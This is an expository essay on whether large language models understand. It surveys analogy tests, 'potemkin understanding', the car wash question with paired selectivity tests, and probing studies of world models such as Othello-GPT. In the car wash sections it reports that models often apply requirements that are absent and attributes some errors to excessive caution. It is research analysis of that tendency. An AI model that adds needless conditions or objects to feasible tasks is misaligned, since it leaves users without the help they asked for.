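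Wrong answers can be informative too. Someone who answers k w b z has moved forward one place instead of two, and may have understood the analogy but miscounted. Someone who answers k w b h has moved forward two places in the ordinary alphabet, which suggests they went back to the familiar order. The answer k w b m follows a cruder rule, "change the last letter to m", that also fits the example.

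Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test of analogy problems. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven alphabets of each kind, and also built alphabets from symbols that aren't letters. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people online. On the simple problems, people did well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply. On problems that combined several changes, people and models both did poorly, even with the ordinary alphabet. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new order, so they could at least follow the instruction to use that order.

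Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new task also tests counting. To solve the problem above, a system has to find the positions of v, m and f in a list of 26 letters, and language models of the time were bad at counting items in lists. Webb and colleagues therefore let GPT-4 write and run short programs. Without being told to, it used programs to look up the letters' positions, then worked out the rule itself. With this help, GPT-4 did about as well as people, and equally well with a second scrambled alphabet the researchers had made up for the purpose.

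GPT-4 with code did about as well as people, but neither did very well. GPT-4 got 40 of 60 problems right when the letters were one step apart and 30 of 60 when they were two steps apart. People also got only about half of the two-step problems right. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid alternative rule. In one problem, for example, x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to put the letters in alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result.

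Counting is a plausible auxiliary factor here. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of steps through the alphabet, but this is easier for them because they can look back at it on the screen. But the experiment changed more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, whereas GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra steps. One result does support the counting explanation. Of ten problems that asked it to extend a sequence by two places, GPT-4 solved only the one where it used code to measure the gap.

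Counting also can't explain everything that Lewis and Mitchell found. They used grids of digits with one digit missing. In the original test, the gap was always at the bottom right. When they moved it, the models did much worse and people didn't. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. Neither side's explanation of the alphabet results would have led one to expect the models to be sensitive to an unfamiliar layout but not to unfamiliar symbols.

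These experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave Webb and colleagues' test to five more recent ones, with 600 problems for each size of step:

| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
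| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, in the earlier study | not given | 51.5% |

The best model now almost never fails, and four of the five models do better than people did on two-step problems. Anyone who concluded from GPT-4's low scores that language models can't make such analogies would have to drop that claim about GPT-5.4 or find a shortcut it used. One possible shortcut is memory, because the problems have been public since 2023, and Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet and didn't repeat Webb and colleagues' check with a new one.

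The low scores also need careful interpretation. On two-step problems that required correcting an out-of-place letter, Qwen3.8-27B got 3 per cent right and GLM-5.3 got 7 per cent. GPT-4 with code had earlier failed all ten of its problems of this type, but each answer followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer, so some of the newer models' errors may be reasonable too. The amount of computation also affects scores. GPT-5.4 got 89.3 per cent of the one-step problems right at its lowest effort setting.

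### Potemkin understanding

A tester can also keep the rules the same and ask for the same knowledge in a different form. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis and colleagues, 2025) found that models often could not use a concept they had defined correctly. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

They begin with why short exams work for people. A teacher can't ask every possible question about rhyme, but people misunderstand rhyme in only so many ways, and a few good questions will catch most of them. Let X be all the questions about a concept and f\* the correct way of answering them. Let H contain every way in which people actually answer them, right or wrong. A set of questions S is a good exam for people if

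f ∈ H and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S implies f = f\*

Any person who passes the exam will also answer every other question about the concept correctly. A system has potemkin understanding if it passes the exam but gets other questions about the concept wrong. By definition no person does this, so the exam is not valid for that system.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, write its own, or edit a text into one. The failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples, on a scale where guessing scores 1, and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. Since guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, a rate of 0.55 means the models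 answered wrongly slightly more than a quarter of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, which is not always true. A pupil can memorise a definition of iambic pentameter and be unable to pick out a line of it, which is why good teachers also ask for examples. A definition alone is therefore a poor test for people too, and the models' failures resemble the pupil's more than the name "potemkin" suggests. But GPT-4o's failure is stranger than the pupil's, because it could both define the rhyme scheme and recognise its own mistake.

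Another objection is that machines shouldn't be judged by human patterns of error. Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but that a machine can be competent without working as people do. A model might have learned a good deal about rhyme and still make mistakes that no person would. Its correct definition would then be a sign of partial understanding rather than a misleading appearance of understanding.

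This is a fair objection to the label, but it doesn't excuse the errors. The word GPT-4o chose doesn't rhyme by anyone's standard, and a model that often misses examples of a concept has a poor grasp of how to apply it, whether or not people make the same mistakes. The pattern of human mistakes does affect how much a tester can infer from a few answers.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that such inferences are risky in both directions. If a person explains a disease well, we expect her to diagnose it and predict its course well, and if she can't explain it, we doubt that she understands it. This usually works because people's abilities tend to go together. In a language model, however, many separate mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to an answer. Queloz and Beckmann compare it to a jury that changes every morning, with each panel working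 from the notes that earlier panels left. The model may therefore reach a right answer through poor reasoning, or give a wrong answer because other mechanisms overrode good reasoning.

If models work this way, GPT-4o's correct definition was weak evidence that it could write a rhyme, and its bad rhyme was weak evidence that it understood nothing about rhyming. In her 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell gives the similar example that a model can write a coherent short story and then answer questions about it in strange, wrong ways. She suggests that systems may understand a subject along one dimension and not another, and that deep understanding might mean understanding it along many.

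### Proofs that nobody had written

Problems that use scrambled alphabets or base nine are unfamiliar, but people have written about both, so a critic can always question whether the training data included similar problems. Open problems in mathematics avoid part of this concern because no text contains their answers.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), the theorem means that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson,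 one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

The system can't have recalled this proof. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so this one didn't depend on a generous reader to make sense of it, as the octopus's "Cool idea, great job!" depended on A. The view that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have already written is therefore very hard to maintain, at least for mathematics.

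A critic might reply that the system tried many combinations of known ideas until one worked. Mitchell raises this possibility about another recent result, an AI solution to a problem about distances between points posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. She describes EURISKO as an early discovery program that combined mathematical ideas and produced hundreds of results, most of them junk, so a person had to pick out the few interesting ones. Still, she considers it creative to bring two unexpected ideas together and make the combination work, and she says she doesn't know how many wrong paths the recent system went down.

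Search probably played a part, as it does when people look for proofs. But the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with the length of a proof, as the number of conversations did for Block's lookup machine, so a system can find a long proof only if something directs the search towards promising steps. On an ability-based account, being able to direct the search in this way for new problems is a large part of understanding mathematics. This ability may belong to the whole research system and not to the model alone, since the program around the model and any checker it uses can also contribute.

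Mitchell also doubts that words like "transfer" still apply when a model has trained on nearly everything people have written about mathematics. The proof of a new theorem may combine techniques that were all in the training data, which is a good reason not to infer that the system would do equally well in a subject it knows little about. The proof can still be new, since human mathematicians also build proofs out of techniques they have read about.

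The proof doesn't affect the arguments that deny understanding in principle. Searle would point out that a man in a room could have produced it by following rules. Harnad would point out that the system may never have handled a physical object, such as a coconut. Harnad's point seems to matter less here, because mathematicians can't handle the objects this theorem is about either.

### Easy questions that models still miss

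*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of each question, the same five averaged 86 per cent. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure a model's best performance and miss its worst.

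The drop from about 97 to 86 per cent could reflect random slips or a specific gap in what the model can do. A system that slipped at random on 3 per cent of its answers would get five in a row right about 86 per cent of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). A model whose errors are scattered like this resembles the tired accountant who sometimes adds up a column wrongly. If a model instead keeps failing the same questions, or fails one variant of a question but not another, its errors are better evidence that it lacks something in particular.

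Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with errors on text. A model that misjudges which of two lines in a picture is longer may still understand "longer", as a person with poor eyesight does. Most of the wrong answers are weak evidence about the models' understanding of language, though they count against the models' grasp of how things look. The other 27 per cent are more relevant to language, but the total number of errors was small.

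Kelly and colleagues also built their questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. They could fail much less often on the easy questions that people ask in everyday use.

### What an uneven record supports

Researchers call this mixture of expert results and simple mistakes "jagged". In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell observes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI systems. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. Every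 model the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

Mitchell infers from such errors that any internal models of the world these systems have are unlike ours. The evidence supports this well. A person who can solve hard math problems will hardly ever subtract the small kiwis, so a system that does both probably represents the problem differently. But an internal model can be unlike ours and still be accurate about many things, so the inference doesn't show that these systems lack understanding.

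Some philosophers and linguists draw stronger conclusions. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) considers tests in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "Some men are playing a sport" follows from a description of males playing soccer. Lappin reports that models do very well on questions like those they trained on, but much less well on questions from other sources. This suggests to him that they match patterns instead of reasoning more deeply.

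People drew the same inference from GPT-4's results with scrambled alphabets, and it has the same weakness here. A drop in performance shows that part of the model's method depended on familiar material, but not that all of it did. GPT-4 did worse at addition in base nine, but could still do it after seeing some examples. Lappin's conclusion is safest when the drop is large, other causes have been ruled out, and it also occurs in newer models.

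People who think that models understand can make the opposite mistake, by treating success on a hard test as strong evidence of many other abilities. It is strong evidence only if those abilities go together in the system that passes, as Dennett assumed they would. In current models they go together less than he assumed, so a model's proof about quantum computers is little reason to trust its advice on cholera or its count of Oliver's kiwis.

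How jagged a record looks also depends on whose standard of difficulty we use. People find it easy to compare two lines and hard to prove theorems, partly because they have eyes and a lot of practice using them. A system that acquired its abilities in a different order could have a record that looks erratic to us but follows from its training. This explains a model's trouble with pictures fairly well, but it explains trouble with the kiwi problem less easily, since school arithmetic and kiwis are both common in the text that models learn from.

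## The car wash question and unstated requirements

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, while others blamed the question for leaving too much out.

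The question requires no picture, spelling or specialist knowledge, so several usual excuses for a wrong answer don't apply. The company Opper soon asked 53 models to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) reports that 11 answered correctly on the first run. When Opper asked each model ten more times, 5 chose "drive" every time and 33 never did. About 10,000 people also answered the question in the same format, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive".

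Presumably almost everyone who chose "walk" knows that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. They probably answered too quickly, as people do when asked about Moses and the Ark, or read the question differently. A single answer of "walk" is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the situation. Wunderlich notes that GPT-5, with seven correct answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But each person answered only once, so we can't tell from the survey whether everyone sometimes gets it wrong or whether some people would always say "walk".

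Correct answers can be misleading too. On the first run, Perplexity's model Sonar answered "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time.

### Removing the requirement

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a model may answer "drive" either because it has registered that the car must be at the car wash or because it answers "drive" whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. A tester can distinguish the two cases by asking about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The first model should now answer "walk", while the second will still answer "drive".

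They built 100 pairs of questions on this principle. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the requirement, because a person can carry a lamp. Let p(A) be how often a model chooses the option that the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and p(R) how often it chooses the same option after the requirement has been removed. Selectivity is

S = p(A) − p(R)

and the balanced score puts it on the scale of ordinary accuracy:

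(1 + S) / 2

A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0 and a balanced score of 0.5, the same as a model that answers by coin toss. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the required option every time the requirement applied, but also 18 per cent of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and its balanced score is 0.91. For the human raters, the same figures are 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867 and 0.93. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore scores slightly below the raters on the paired test, though it would have scored above them on a test with only the first question of each pair.

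Selectivity tests the kind of what-if question that Woodward tied to understanding, but it tests only one change at a time. A high score on the couch and the lamp therefore doesn't show that a model understands furniture in general.

Of the ten models Li and colleagues tested in July 2026, only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, scoring 0.876. GPT-5.4 scored 0.610 and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.410. The human score is somewhat inflated because the test included only pairs for which at least four of five raters agreed on each answer, and the score was calculated from those same ratings.

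All ten models assumed a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. They may still have grasped the situation. Walking to the car wash without the car defeats the purpose of the trip, whereas driving there for a gift card only wastes a little fuel, so a cautious adviser unsure of the user's plans might lean towards "drive". But the raters made this mistake much less often, and the two versions differed by at most a few words. A model that gives the same advice for a couch and a lamp is at least not using the difference between them.

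### Changing the distance

If a model says "walk" because the car wash is close, moving the car wash further away should change its answer. Li and colleagues tried this with seven models whose weights are public, which let them calculate the exact probability of each answer. They used the score

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. They varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash and for a trip to get coffee. Distance is a good reason to walk or drive to a coffee shop. For the car wash it is irrelevant, so a model that let the requirement settle the matter would have a score below zero at every distance, and its curve would be flat.

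None of the seven curves was flat. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, which makes "walk" about 4,400 times as probable as "drive" for coffee and about 130 times as probable for the car wash. Both scores fell as the distance grew, and the model first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The requirement therefore shifted the curve towards driving, but Qwen3-32B still gave the right answer only when the car wash was far enough away.

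GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" for all six wordings of the car wash question, but its curve had the same shape. It barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, scoring 0.9, so a modest shift took its score below zero. Someone who saw only its answers to the original question would have concluded that it had reasoned about where the car had to be.

Some of the shift may be unrelated to the requirement, because the car wash questions mention a car and the coffee questions don't, and the word alone could make "drive" more probable. The models also had to answer without writing anything first, so the result covers only their immediate preferences. But distance and similar cues also affect written answers. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 19 everyday scenarios, and the average accuracy of 14 models rose from 70.0 to 76.1 and then 84.3 per cent as the misleading cue became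 weaker.

### Which requirements models miss

The 100 pairs cover five types of requirement. The results below combine all ten models:

| Requirement | Example of ignoring it | p(A) | p(R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | leaving the car at home when it needs washing | 72.9% | 18.8% | 0.54 |
| Capability | carrying a sofa on foot | 92.3% | 20.6% | 0.72 |
| Validity | driving on a flat tyre | 99.5% | 21.5% | 0.78 |
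| Scope | going to a petrol station for a tyre repair | 99.6% | 21.4% | 0.78 |
| Procedure | going to a shop that is closed | 99.7% | 28.0% | 0.72 |

Models almost never missed the last three types, so a general inability to notice unstated requirements can't explain the car wash failure. They had particular trouble with things that need to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average.

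The models also differed greatly on presence requirements. Llama 4 Scout chose correctly 28 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 47 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. The claim that language models can't answer these questions correctly was therefore already false in July 2026, although it would have been a fair summary of most of Opper's results in February.

The question may be difficult partly because the car is both a means of transport and the thing that needs washing. In most text about whether to walk or drive, the car is only a means of transport. A closed shop doesn't create this confusion. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but a tester could compare the car with objects that people never travel in, such as a broken lawnmower that has to get to a repair shop.

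### Instructions that seem to help

Li and colleagues tested three instructions that might help models notice unstated requirements. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity score by 0.041, the only gain among the 12 combinations of model and instruction that survived their statistical correction.

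In an earlier, looser test of 500 questions, telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions seemed to work well, raising the share of questions it got right in all ten attempts from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent. On the paired questions, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04, because it applied absent requirements more often and hardly improved on real ones, even though it still missed about half of the presence requirements. The two tests also differ in format and scoring, so pairing may not fully explain the difference in results.

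A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. The model applied absent requirements about 43 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, while its accuracy on real requirements barely changed. This decline would not have shown up in a test without pairs.

Graders can make the same mistake as the models. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark answers to pairs of questions. When they told it the requirement from the first question of each pair, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the second question as wrong. It agreed with the official marking every time when given only the question and the correct answer.

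### Why models say "walk"

Missing information may explain some of the failures on the car wash question, but not most of them. The question doesn't specify where the car is, and the user might have some other reason for going there. When Jo added that the user was at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials, compared with none in 20 without these facts.

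The pairs are stronger evidence against this explanation. Human raters had agreed on the answer to every question, but the models missed more than a quarter of the presence requirements. The explanation is more plausible for the car wash question itself. Li and colleagues had their own car wash scenario, with a gift card as the alternative errand, but it failed their validation even after a rewrite and isn't among the 100 pairs. They don't report why it failed, so the raters may have objected to the gift card version or to the wording.

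A second possibility is that the models have learned how people talk about cars and short distances, but not that washing a car requires having it there. Several results count against this, at least for some models. When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself 95 per cent of the time. Jo acknowledges that this is a leading question. The model gave stronger evidence when Jo told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, without giving it any new facts about the car. It got 17 of 20 trials right. In all 17 it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures as getting the person there.

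Jo didn't pair the car wash question with one about buying a gift card, so these instructions might also have made the model tell someone buying a gift card to drive. But the model's descriptions of the task mention the car's presence, which a general preference for driving wouldn't explain. This suggests the model could supply the missing requirement once it had to name the goal.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question correctly in all 100 trials when given only short instructions. When the same instructions were part of a much longer prompt for an interview-coaching product, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One reply began "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. Jo argues that directions such as "Lead with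 specifics" led the model to state its conclusion before doing the reasoning. A person who blurts out a wrong answer and then explains why it is wrong has understood the question, even if only after answering.

The amount of reasoning seems to matter in other models too. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said the models that failed were typically small or had their "thinking" setting switched off. Opper's results partly support this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never.

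These results better fit a third explanation, which is that a prominent cue outweighs a fact the model has grasped. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue for this explanation in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* They tested 12 models on 1,145 tasks that are impossible as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and that include numbers inviting a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined the task 54.8 per cent of the time. Other models often noticed the problem but carried on. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the original task, the models could often state it.

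Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but that the prominent details suppress it. However, the follow-up questions concerned cases where a model had already noticed the problem and complied anyway, so it is unsurprising that it knew the fact. The answers are much weaker evidence about cases where the model never mentioned the problem. Wu and colleagues also selected tasks that made models fail, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. They report that simple prompts close much of the gap, but such prompts might also make a model object to tasks that are possible, as DeepSeek R1's reaction to the fourth instruction suggests.

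The distance curves also support the idea that a cue can outweigh a fact, since both the distance and the purpose of the trip affected the answer. But that idea doesn't explain why models sometimes tell people to drive for a gift card, when the short distance favours walking and nothing requires a car. Excessive caution is a more likely cause of those errors, so the models probably have at least two faults.

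Li and colleagues say their claims concern behaviour, not internal computation. A model that represents the requirement but gives it too little weight could produce the same curve as one that has only learned to associate washing cars with driving. Telling the two apart requires looking inside the model, where mechanisms that favour different answers may compete.

### The models of autumn 2026

The original question is now a poor test. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, says models have learned the answer because people discussed it so widely online. In Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all gave the right answer. The wording had changed from "drive" to "take my car", which makes the car's role more obvious. Sonar Pro's explanation also mentioned the car wash test by name.

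Newer tests with unstated problems are more informative about the latest models. *FDE-Gym* (2026) gives AI agents the same tasks with and without stating the constraints on a solution. When the agents had to find the constraints themselves, the scores of the three leading models fell by 0.28 on average. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 0.82 to 0.62 and GPT-6 Astra from 0.73 to 0.39. Finding a client's constraints takes more than common sense, so a competent person new to the job might lose some points too.

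*EnigmaForge* (2026) tests whether a model can work out the facts of a story and take the action they require. When nobody stated the problem, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80.1 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 22.0 per cent, although Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-best score for recovering the facts. Claude Opus 5.5 evidently knew most of what it needed but did not act on it. A model that waits for instructions before acting would get the same result, and its waiting may reflect how its developers trained it to behave more than what it understands.

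The two tests rank these models in opposite orders, so a model's skill at finding a client's constraints poorly predicts whether it will act on a problem in a story. Neither result measures selectivity. Testing whether the newest models have overcome the car wash failure would require new pairs about objects that have to be in a particular place, with answers nobody has yet discussed online.

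## What is found inside the models

Different faults can produce the same answers to the car wash question, so researchers also examine how a network gets from the question to the answer. They often look for a world model, an internal structure that mirrors the parts and dependencies of some domain and that the network uses to answer questions. A system can fail on an unfamiliar question because it has no world model of the subject or has one but doesn't use it properly. Only the first failure counts directly against understanding on model-based accounts like those Chen and colleagues describe.

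Much of this research uses small networks trained on one narrow task. Researchers know exactly what a correct model of a board game or a street map would contain, so they can check whether a network has one.

### Reading information off a network

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. A probe takes such a list and guesses something about the text, such as whether a word is a noun. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

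p = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the list of numbers from the network, and the matrix A and the list b contain the probe's weights. The sum Ah + b gives a score for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers adjust A and b using examples with known answers, without changing the network, and then test the probe on new examples.

A probe that almost always identifies nouns may have found this information in the network, or it may have learned to identify nouns by itself. If the network's activity still contains the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe can work out anything that follows from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated the two possibilities by also training probes on a meaningless task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, to match the 45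 parts of speech in the real task, so "cat" might always have label 12. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label.

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the parts of speech right and 71.2 per cent of the random labels. A larger probe with an extra layer got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The larger probe's score on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe did nearly as well on labels that ELMo could not have encoded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, still recommends comparing a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.

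Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the network contains the information, which may have no effect on its answers. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations the probe reads and see whether the output changes to match.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did both with a network they called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc's colour therefore depends on the moves made since it was placed.

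Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. It was never given the rules or told which squares are next to each other. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the next move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

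The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong, but probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. These larger probes got about 25 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so their low error rate depended on what the network had learned in training. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported that a linear probe can read the board if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, instead of by colour. The first linear probes did badly because they were trained to find the information in a different form from the one the network used, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that a network lacks something.

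To see whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on square E6. They changed the network's activity in small steps until the probe read a black one:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the activity, x′ is the activity after one step, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they want, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated this in several layers, because later layers partly restored the original disc. Then they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every illegal move it included and every legal one it left out. Over 1,000 edited boards, it made an average of 0.12 errors. Its predictions before the edit would have produced 2.68.

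In another 1,000 cases, the edited boards were positions that no legal game can reach. The network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for its predictions before the edit. Its training could not have included any of these boards, so it must have learned more than which moves usually follow which positions. This is strong evidence that a network trained only on sequences can apply rules to unfamiliar situations. But Li and colleagues put the strange boards into the network directly, so the result doesn't show that it would build the right board from a strange list of moves.

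Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features of the board.

### Programs and what they do

Lists of Othello moves are not much like language. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a case closer to Bender and Koller's example of a model trained on Java code without seeing what the code does. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program moves a robot around a grid, and allowed five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

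The network trained on 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. Each program followed five pairs of grids that showed where things were before and after it ran. After training, the network could write a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids.

Jin and Rinard trained probes on the network's internal states as it wrote programs, to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The training text never showed where the robot was partway through a program. A linear probe scored 63.2 per cent, and a probe with one extra layer scored 79.1 per cent. Both scores rose during the second half of training, along with the network's ability to write correct programs.

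Jin and Rinard tested whether the network had stored only the instructions it had written, while the probe computed their effects. They changed what the instructions meant, so that in one version "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They then trained a new probe on the same network activity to read where the robot would be under the new meanings. If the network had stored only the instructions, the new probe should have done as well as the old one. Among probes with one extra layer, the new one scored 66.7 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent for the original.

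The difference of 12.4 points is better evidence than the original 79.1 per cent, because it is much harder to attribute to the probe. It suggests that the network had learned something about what the instructions do. But Jin and Rinard have weaker evidence that the network uses this information, because they did not edit the robot's position inside the network the way Li and colleagues edited the board.

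The experiment also doesn't quite refute Bender and Koller's example, because the training text included each program's results. But Bender and Koller had thought a network would need to be equipped to interpret such results, and Jin and Rinard trained theirs only to predict the next token. This supports Michael's side of that dispute.

### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that legal moves can be poor evidence of a world model. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until all are full. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

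The main experiment used directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network trained on the shortest routes and another on random routes. Both almost always chose a legal next turn, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

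Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn. These are the shares of routes that stayed valid:

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on random routes did much better, but it failed another test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any directions that can follow one can also follow the other. The network treated such pairs consistently only about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew a map from its routes, some streets labelled "north-west" ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate was much more accurate, so the network's errors were not just random. They concluded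 that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random routes and found a good map. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from its activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy. To test whether the network used the map, they edited its activity to move the taxi's recorded position to another intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position, which it never did without the edit.

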